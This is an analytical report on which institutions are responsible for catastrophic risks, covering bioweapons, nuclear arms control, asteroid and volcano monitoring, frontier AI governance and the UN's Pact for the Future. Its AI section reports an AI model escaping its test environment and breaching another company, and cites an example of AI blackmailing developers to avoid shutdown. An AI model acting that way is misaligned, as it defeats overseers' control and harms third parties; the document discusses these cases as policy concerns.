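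A state that suspects another of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. The accusation was almost certainly baseless, but even a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members would face a veto.

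Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons again after it joined the chemical convention in 2013. But the organisation's inspectors helped establish that it had done so, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. No comparable verification exists for biological weapons.

The biological convention also has no body to track scientific developments. Rhodes and Kemp note that the chemical organisation has a scientific advisory board, while research institutes and academies do much of this work for the biological convention without official standing. For engineered pandemics this may be the more urgent gap, because the danger grows as new techniques make pathogens easier to modify. A treaty between states also does little by itself to stop individuals. A 2004 Security Council resolution requires every country to keep biological,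 chemical and nuclear weapons out of their hands, but leaves enforcement to each country.

### Who is responsible for nuclear war

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. That job is much narrower than managing nuclear risk as a whole, though many people would name the IAEA as the body responsible for it. The Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, let the agency inspect only some civilian sites. It has no say over how many warheads they keep, how quickly they could launch them, or on what grounds they would do so.

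The agency can detect a problem within its remit and still be unable to solve it. In February 2003 it reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons.

Limits on existing arsenals have come mostly from agreements between the United States and Russia, which own almost 90% of the world's warheads. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit. Either government can still limit its arsenal voluntarily, but the other now has fewer ways to check that it has done so.

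These agreements reduced the danger a great deal while they lasted. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. But no institution was responsible for assessing whether the remaining number could still cause a nuclear winter, and the two governments could let the limits lapse without answering to anyone else.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war, from the blast to the climate and food supply of the whole planet. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it. The panel's report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of this kind since the late 1980s. Because no government controls the panel, it can assess one existential risk with more authority than any single government could. But it has no power over nuclear arsenals, and its work ends with the report unless states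 renew its mandate.

### Why asteroids were easier

Asteroid defence is cheap. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 3 km wide hits the Earth roughly every 10 million years. If such an impact killed everyone, then at $10 million per life, removing the risk would be worth about $340 million a year to the United States alone. NASA spends close to that on asteroid defence, and smaller impacts add to the benefit. The assumption that everyone would die is too pessimistic, and telescopes can't remove the whole risk, but the calculation shows why one rich country might pay without waiting for the rest.

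Protection against asteroids also needs few participants, because it depends on the best single effort. Extra contributors are still useful because independent teams can catch each other's errors. Another country's asteroid telescope, unlike its missiles, threatens nobody. China plans its own early-warning system, with spacecraft to look for asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

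Above all, nobody makes asteroids or gains from them. In February 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an astronomer from Moscow sat on the warning network's steering committee with colleagues from NASA and ESA. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the agencies of China, Japan and Pakistan among those at a meeting in October 2025, with India's as an observer. NASA is not on the list, and the American government was shut down that week.

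Countries' interests could conflict again if a real threat appeared. A spacecraft that pushed an asteroid too weakly might move the point of impact from one country to another. A failed attempt to deflect 2024 YR4 could have shifted the danger along a line crossing parts of three continents. Whoever launched the mission would be choosing, in part, who bore the risk of failure. SMPAG can discuss such a choice but has no authority to make it.

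Severe solar storms meet the same conditions fairly well. Nobody causes them, satellites can detect them, and a shared forecast helps every country protect its electricity grid. Research on growing food without normal sunlight also meets the conditions fairly well. Natural pandemics meet them only partly, because countries can gain by hiding an outbreak and a weak health system anywhere can let one spread. Biological weapons and nuclear war fail the most important condition, because the states whose cooperation matters most are those that own the weapons or fear that a rival does.

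### Volcanoes without a guardian

Very large volcanic eruptions have no counterpart to the asteroid network's formal warnings or its plan for who notifies whom, although they should also be an easy case. Nobody profits from them, relatively few countries have the most dangerous volcanoes, and the instruments to monitor them are cheap compared with a space telescope.

National geological agencies monitor the volcanoes in their own countries, and many volcanoes in poorer countries have few instruments or none. The best international system is a network of nine centres that warn pilots about volcanic ash. Their mandate is to keep aircraft out of ash clouds, so they have no reason to assess how an eruption would affect the next two harvests.

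Eruptions smaller than a supereruption can also do worldwide harm. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, cooled the planet, and crops failed in Europe and North America the following summer. Today's world could probably absorb a similar shock better, though it also depends more on trade in food. Cassidy and Mani's estimate of 1 in 6 per century covers eruptions of about that size. Such an eruption is far more likely this century than an asteroid impact large enough to have the same effect.

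Asteroid defence had several advantages besides the favourable incentives. Space agencies already had telescopes and rockets and welcomed another use for them. Congress gave NASA a numerical target. On 15 February 2013, an object 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, a vivid reminder of the hazard. UN delegates were meeting in Vienna that month to consider the plan for the warning network and SMPAG. Experts had already worked on the plan for years, but the explosion probably helped it.

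Vivid volcanic eruptions have occurred too, but most were local disasters that national agencies could handle. Volcanologists have no large agency with a technology to offer and no law that sets a target. The remedy, mostly seismometers, satellite images and stored food, is also less appealing than a spacecraft. A government could start with the cheapest part by paying for instruments on the most dangerous unmonitored volcanoes and naming an office to receive the warnings.

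## Who is responsible for catastrophic risk from AI?

Unlike very large volcanic eruptions, advanced AI gets a great deal of attention from powerful institutions, including some of the world's richest companies, several legislatures and the United Nations. It is therefore a good test of whether attention leads anyone to take responsibility. By December 2026, these institutions had taken only partial responsibility. Companies decide what to build and release, a few governments can penalise them, and UN bodies study and discuss the results.

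Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that three threats call for international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Misuse could include an engineered pandemic. A permanent concentration of power would be close to what Ord calls unrecoverable dystopia, and loss of control is the main reason he rates AI as the largest existential risk.

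### What companies decide for themselves

Each leading developer has written a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities a model could have, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer then tests new models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

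On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model widely but initially limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had defined the threshold, judged that the model had reached it, and decided who would get access. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had a financial interest in such decisions.

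Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that the least careful developers would then determine the pace of development. This may well be true, but it means each company's caution depends on what its rivals do, a problem that a public authority normally solves.

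Outside evaluators now have much more access to AI companies than they used to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

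Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access, but bank examiners work for an authority that can restrict or close the bank. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them.

The need for such an authority became clearer in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general then demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence. The attorneys general could investigate the breach, but nobody outside OpenAI had been responsible for checking beforehand that the test was safe.

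### What the law requires

Some binding law exists. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or order a model off the European market. However, the Act mainly governs models that companies offer in Europe, and a loss of control could begin inside an American laboratory before any release.

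CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US federal government's active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models), but also finds an emerging consensus that companies should at least publish safety frameworks.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing a broader draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as requiring independent audits and transparency reports. The broader draft had drawn objections because it would have overridden state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, liked its focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it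 replaced.

By 4 December there were three main proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much the regulator could demand in advance:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
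- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

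The SAFE AI Act comes closest to assigning responsibility for catastrophic AI risk, because it covers the period before release and gives someone the power to slow development. But 18 months is a long time in this field, and none of the three is law.

Any of them would also depend on who does the testing, which could be private firms or a government laboratory. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, argues in a press release carried by Capitol Releases for a competitive market of independent verifiers, because technology moves faster than any fixed rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors built from nothing. It adds that a federal testing requirement is only as effective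 as the testing agency's staff and tools allow. The government laboratory looks like the better choice, because a private assessor with only five possible customers could lose much of its business by offending one of them.

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, but it wrote these rules mostly with content in mind. In November 2026, its planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). The same month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But China has not said which body would be allowed to stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous model.

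Even excellent laws in both the United States and China would leave a gap. An American regulator could block an American model without affecting a Chinese one of similar ability, and a Chinese regulator would face the same problem. Each government would then face pressure to be lenient for the same reason companies do.

### The UN's panel and its Geneva meeting

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointments.

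The panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, much as the UN's climate panel does. It published its first report just before the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In interviews collected in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, stressed that the report offers every government independent science from every region.

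That matters because most governments have no laboratory that could test a frontier model. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, noted that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves other countries with many questions. The panel has also reacted quickly to events. In September, after the Hugging Face breach, it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). *Statement* was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

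The panel performs two of the six functions of a responsible body for AI, assessing the risk and warning about it. It has no right to inspect a model or demand a company's test results, so its evidence on the newest systems is limited to what companies and outside researchers publish. Its mandate also excludes military uses, so it would not cover an AI system that helped to command nuclear forces, even though such a system could be among the most dangerous ever built.

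The Dialogue is weaker still, because it produces a summary by the co-chairs, as the Assembly's resolution provides, and creates no new obligations for states. Egriselda López of El Salvador, its other co-chair, called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance, open to companies and civil society as well as governments. Its next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

### What was asked for in September 2026

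Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reported his complaint that most people accept the need to govern AI but little has happened. He wanted the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. His example of AI that is "too powerful" was a system that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

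A week later, Türk gave more detail in an open letter. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked the states that host frontier companies to make those companies report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights, and to verify what the companies' models can do. He also wanted countries to build agreement through multilateral institutions, but did not propose a new institution.

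Secretary-General António Guterres was no more specific. On 16 September he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that he thinks voluntary pauses will not work if only a few countries take part. He pointed to the scientific panel as the source of evidence, and in his last address to the Assembly he called for "responsible pacing". That was a more modest request than the AI agency he had favoured in 2023, inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although the danger had grown.

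Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that inspects chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson repeats a May 2023 call for an international AI safety body by The Elders, a group of former leaders to which she belongs. The Elders wanted an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and observed that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for the work.

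On 21 September 2026, The Elders said that governments "have failed to assume their responsibility" to protect people against existential and other threats from AI. They asked the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards.

Two days later Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council. Bengio asked for a shared way to define and report AI incidents. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do. The United States has more control over frontier developers than any other country, but President Trump had already told the Assembly that it "rejects" global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI,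 Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

In November Amodei set out domestic legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table puts it beside the September requests.

| Who asked | Main request | Institution | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türk | Red lines, incident reports, verified capabilities | Existing multilateral institutions | Mainly the states that host developers |
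| Guterres | Responsible pacing by many countries together | The existing panel, for evidence | National governments |
| The Elders, including Robinson | Common safety standards, starting with the US and China | An international AI safety body (their call since 2023) | Whoever the treaty named |
| Amodei | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A national regulator | The government, which could block risky training |

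Amodei's plan is the most detailed of these and the only one that says when development should wait, though he opposes a general pause. It would give the decisive power to one national government, in practice the American one, and everyone else would have to rely on its judgement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Amodei does have an interest, since Anthropic could bear compliance costs more easily than a small rival. But large companies can more easily bear the cost of almost any safety rule for an expensive technology, so his interest is a reason to check the details rather than to have no rule.

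### Seven kinds of institution

Researchers had worked out most of the options by 2023. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues described four in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to develop AI and share it with poorer countries, and a project to give safety researchers access to large computers and advanced models. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* and sorted the proposals into seven types by function. The table lists these types and what came closest to each in late 2026.

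| Type | Example from another field | Closest thing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Climate panel | The UN's scientific panel |
| Building political consensus and norms | Climate conferences | The Global Dialogue; a series of AI summits since 2023 |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | Civil aviation body | A network of national AI testing institutes; a Council of Europe treaty |
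| Enforcing standards or restrictions | IAEA inspections | None worldwide; the EU enforces its own law |
| Stabilising and responding to emergencies | WHO's emergency system | None |
| Joint research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Joint tests by national institutes, but no shared laboratory |
| Sharing benefits and access | Vaccine funds | Small training schemes; an organisation China proposed in 2025 |

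States have mostly built the types of institution that demand the least of them. Scientific reports and conferences don't restrict governments, but enforcement and emergency response require them to hand over information or accept orders. Later proposals would combine several types. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. Under this proposal, a core group of countries could start, provided the rules eventually applied to all. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* proposes smaller first steps, including an observatory to give early warning and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

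### How far the nuclear comparison holds

An "IAEA for AI" is the most popular proposal of the enforcement type. The IAEA can do its work because a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as enough for a weapon, and check that no such amount is missing.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, a single Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, and the data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily. An agency could count the chips and ask operators what they were using each large cluster for. This would work best for training, because anyone who steals or downloads a trained model can, unlike with plutonium, copy it at almost no cost. Developers also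 keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so the agency would have to tighten any chip-based limit regularly.

A more serious difficulty is political. The IAEA has no say over existing arsenals, so an exact copy for AI would inspect every country except the United States and China. That might slow the spread of dangerous systems, but loss of control is most likely to begin with the most advanced ones, so an AI agency would need to start with those two countries.

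The timetable for nuclear oversight is discouraging too. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites, and states agreed on stronger inspections six years later.

The nuclear convention on accident notification may be a better model. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and it requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders. They probably agreed so quickly because it doesn't restrict anyone's reactors. A similar treaty for AI would provide the incident reporting that Bengio and Altman requested. It would help countries warn each other, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

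### Who heard about the weaknesses in cryptography

The events of early December 2026 show how warning works without such a treaty. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every country that uses these systems. They are not an existential risk, but a company that discovered something much worse would face the same choices.

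Anthropic and OpenAI first told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they did so "promptly" and then consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The public heard on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US notices issued that day. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, so readers abroad had to judge for themselves how alarmed to be.

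Britain learned of the discovery from a US briefing, and its cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the findings were theirs. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027. They also recommended that others switch faster, according to Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

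So the companies and the US government agreed on the disclosure between themselves, and the statement does not specify who would have made the final decision if they had disagreed. It mentions no international body, and no treaty required the companies to notify one. The UN's scientific panel has no procedure for receiving secret findings.

Much of this was sensible, because publishing the methods would have helped criminals before anyone could switch. Security researchers normally tell whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and with software that is the manufacturer. No manufacturer can fix a weakness in mathematics, so the companies had to choose whom to tell first, and they chose their own government. One of the agencies involved, the NSA, protects American networks but also intercepts foreign communications, and an unpublished weakness is useful for both jobs. Nothing suggests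 that the NSA has exploited these weaknesses, but a foreign government might still wonder why it was told later than an agency that may be reading its messages.

In July Anthropic had made a different choice about other results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Both decisions look defensible, but they rested on the company's judgement and not on a rule that other developers would have to follow.

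Governments must notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable deadline for reporting their discoveries, and they are keeping the exact timelines private, so other governments cannot tell how long they went without a warning.

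## What has the United Nations been asked to do, and what did it agree to?

States can write separate notification rules for each hazard, such as outbreaks or AI, but nobody knows which hazard will cause the next catastrophe. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that the UN also prepare for catastrophes of any kind. In 2024 member states adopted much of his language but gave him almost none of the authority he asked for.

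### What Guterres proposed

World leaders asked Guterres for recommendations in September 2020, during the first year of Covid-19. He responded in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), warning that technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals were making catastrophic and even existential risks more likely. He thought states should act without waiting for agreed definitions of these risks. He also wanted preparations that did not depend on the type of crisis, because the next disaster could be anything from a biological attack to a failed experiment.

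Four of his proposals would have worked across hazards:

- An Emergency Platform would bring governments, international agencies, companies and experts together during a global crisis.
- A Futures Lab would combine the UN's scattered work on foresight. It would study the long-term effects of major policies, report on catastrophic risks and help governments plan further ahead.
- A report on foresight and global risk would go to member states every five years.
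- The Trusteeship Council, a UN body that had not worked since 1994, would become a forum acting on behalf of future generations.

The last proposal came closest to a general mandate over existential risk. The Trusteeship Council supervised 11 territories on their way to self-government and suspended its work after the last of them, Palau, became independent. Guterres suggested that it could advise on the global commons (the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space), global public goods and "managing global public risks". Its advice would not have been binding, but a permanent UN organ would have had the job of considering the risks together.

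Kofi Annan, an earlier Secretary-General, made a similar proposal in 1997, that the Trusteeship Council should look after the global environment. In 2005 world leaders agreed instead that the Trusteeship Council had no functions left and that the UN Charter should no longer mention it. They never made that change, because amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The last amendment took effect in 1973.

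Giving the Council a new purpose would probably require an amendment too. Its only members are currently the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are an odd choice to protect future generations because they all have nuclear weapons. But the General Assembly could give the same advisory task to an ordinary committee without amending the Charter, so the need for an amendment doesn't fully explain why states haven't assigned it.

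Guterres avoided asking for a new institution. He wrote that better governance of global public goods did not require one, and that the Emergency Platform would not be a permanent body. So even if states had accepted all his proposals, nobody would have become responsible for reducing the total risk.

### How the Emergency Platform would have worked

Guterres set out the details in a March 2023 UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*. The platform would be a set of protocols that the UN agreed on in advance and activated when needed.

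It was meant for "complex global shocks", events that severely disrupt life for a large share of the world's population and have knock-on effects in several sectors. Guterres counted at least two this century: Covid-19 and the 2022 surge in food and energy prices. His list of possible future shocks included pandemics, biological attacks or accidents, the loss of digital connections, major events in outer space, and unforeseen dangers. The list did not name war or AI, though in 2021 he had mentioned a new war, a nuclear event and technology "gone awry" as possible crises.

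The platform would have worked as follows:

1. Trigger. The Secretary-General would consider how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it affected, how many sectors it involved, and whether existing bodies could handle it.
2. Decision. The Secretary-General would decide alone, after consulting the President of the General Assembly, the responsible agencies, the national or regional authorities concerned and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council. None of them would have a veto.
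3. Participation. The Secretary-General would choose the participants, who could include willing governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, charities and scientists. Each would make a specific commitment, such as money or a change of policy, and answer for keeping it.
4. Support. Agencies would lend staff from a list prepared in advance, and the first costs would come out of existing budgets.
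5. End. The platform would run for a fixed period. The Secretary-General could extend it for as long as necessary, reporting regularly to the General Assembly.

In 2021 Guterres wrote that a large enough crisis would trigger the platform automatically. In the 2023 brief, "automatically" meant only that the Secretary-General would not need new permission each time. The brief set no numerical threshold like the asteroid network's 1%, and it would be hard to choose one number that suited both a pandemic and a cyberattack. Without a threshold, the Secretary-General would have to judge in the middle of a crisis whether it was bad enough to trigger the platform.

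If an eruption the size of Tambora's dimmed the sun and threatened the next two harvests, the volcanic ash centres would warn pilots, and the World Food Programme would look for grain for the hungriest countries. The Secretary-General could point out that the crisis also affected trade and finance, which neither body handles, and convene the main grain exporters, shipping companies and the International Monetary Fund. The most useful commitment would probably be a promise by exporters not to ban food sales abroad. The platform could not have forbidden a ban, but it could have brought governments together sooner and recorded their promises.

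The platform would have been much less useful against dangers that must be prevented. It would have started only after a shock had begun, so it could not have stopped anyone from making a pathogen or losing control of an AI system. It would also have needed governments and agencies that still existed to convene.

Guterres could already do some of this without new powers. In April 2022 he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance and recruited six heads of state and government to support it. The General Assembly welcomed the group a month later. The platform would mainly have made responses faster, because agencies would have known their roles and had staff ready before the next crisis. States therefore did less harm by turning it down, but it is also harder to see what they had to fear from it.

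### What states agreed to in 2024

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution with 56 actions that is not legally binding, in New York on 22 September 2024. In its opening paragraphs, they acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Guterres had suggested that the summit could have a separate track on major risks, including agreement on an Emergency Platform. Instead, the Pact covers the subject in Action 54, near the end of the last chapter.

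In Action 54 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, states asked Secretary-General Guterres to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks. They kept his definition of such shocks almost unchanged and promised to uphold his role in bringing governments together, but left out the platform, protocols and trigger he had proposed. They also told him to stay "within existing authorities", although he had asked for "a standing authority" to act.

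They also specified that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock, although it could affect several sectors. A large nuclear war would do so almost at once, but the wording discourages UN staff from planning for one in advance, when planning would be most useful.

An earlier draft had gone further. Global Policy Forum (2024), an organisation that monitors the UN, collected governments' reactions to it. The United States, then under President Biden, welcomed the draft's call for "protocols for emergency platforms". The G77, the main group of developing countries, asked for more on education, disaster risk reduction and the responsibilities of rich countries. The G77's members make up about two-thirds of the UN, so a proposal on global catastrophes is unlikely to succeed unless it also serves their more immediate needs.

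States negotiated most of the text in closed meetings, so it is hard to tell whose objections led to the platform's removal. When Guterres first consulted delegations, they liked the idea but asked what would activate the platform, who would belong to it and who would pay. They also worried that it would duplicate existing bodies. Action 54 responds to these concerns with repeated assurances about national consent and existing mandates. A government at the centre of an outbreak, for example, might not want the Secretary-General to declare a global emergency after consulting it but without its consent.

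Russia objected to the Pact as a whole. On the day of its adoption, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, though Argentina dissociated itself from it, also citing national sovereignty. Russia and Argentina were objecting to the UN's power over states, not to preparing for catastrophe, but any body with real authority over existential risk would provoke the same objections.

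| Proposal in 2021 | What states did in the Pact | Main obstacle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Platform | Weakened it to a request to "consider approaches" | Concerns about sovereignty, duplication and the Secretary-General's discretion | No platform; an internal team has written a paper |
| Futures Lab | Gave general support to strategic foresight | None, because the Secretary-General could act alone | The UN has set up a small lab that promotes foresight methods |
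| Regular global risk report | Left it to the Secretary-General | None, for the same reason | Two reports, in 2024 and 2026 |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Dropped it | The Charter, and little support | Still dormant |
| Revived Scientific Advisory Board | Took note of it | None, because Guterres had already revived it | At work since 2023 |

The proposals that survived best are those Guterres could carry out with his own staff. States did create new bodies for one hazard, AI. The scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI grew out of a digital agreement, which states attached to the Pact along with a Declaration on Future Generations.

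### Progress since the Pact

The Secretary-General's office leads the work on Action 54. The UN's online tracker, *Action 54(a)*, records two steps as completed. The first was to set up an internal task team, due by April 2025. The second was to prepare a short paper, due by June, with definitions, a map of existing mechanisms and a plan for involving member states. Consultations with states were due in the last quarter of 2025, but in January 2026 the tracker still described them as upcoming.

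Mapping the existing mechanisms is useful because the office can't find the gaps without it. But the tracker measures whether officials have completed their paperwork, not whether the UN could respond to a global food shortage any faster than it did in 2022.

States have held several meetings on the Pact since then. Germany and Namibia, which had led the negotiations, organised a briefing with the Secretary-General's office in February 2026, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings. IISD also reported that speakers at a stocktaking meeting on 14 July repeatedly said success would mean "tangible improvements in people's lives". That standard works well for schools and clinics but poorly for preventing catastrophes, because people don't notice when a pandemic has been prevented. If states apply it when they review the Pact in 2028, Action 54 will probably look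 like one of the less important actions, whatever states have done about it.

### What the funding crisis does to foresight

The UN has also had less money for this work. At the end of 2025, member states owed about $1.6 billion to its regular budget. The United States, the largest contributor, owes the most. In January 2026, Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse". The General Assembly had just approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and abolished more than 2,500 posts.

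How much foresight and risk work the UN has lost is hard to measure because the work is spread across small teams in many agencies. These teams are as easy to cut as national preparations for rare disasters. A humanitarian agency that has to choose between feeding refugees this month and studying a possible collapse of harvests will understandably feed the refugees.

The cuts also weaken the plan for the Emergency Platform, which relied on agencies to lend it staff and pay its initial costs from existing budgets. Some of those agencies now have less to spare, including the World Health Organization, which would be central to any pandemic response. If states revived the platform now, they would probably need to give it a small fund of its own.

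In January 2026 the United States also announced that it was withdrawing from 31 UN bodies, including the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN agencies meet. The Board can still meet because governments are not members, but the decision shows how little support the Board can expect from the United States.

Guterres is trying to manage the crisis through UN80, a reform programme that aims to cut costs and merge overlapping work. In April 2026, diplomats discussed how it fits with the Pact. IISD's *Member States Explore Alignment Between UN80, Pact for the Future* (2026) reports that a paper for the meeting listed problems at the UN, including too many mandates, scarce resources and poor coordination. UN80 could help with existential risk if it brought scattered risk teams together. But governments already complain that the UN has too many mandates, so this is a bad time to propose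 a new one.

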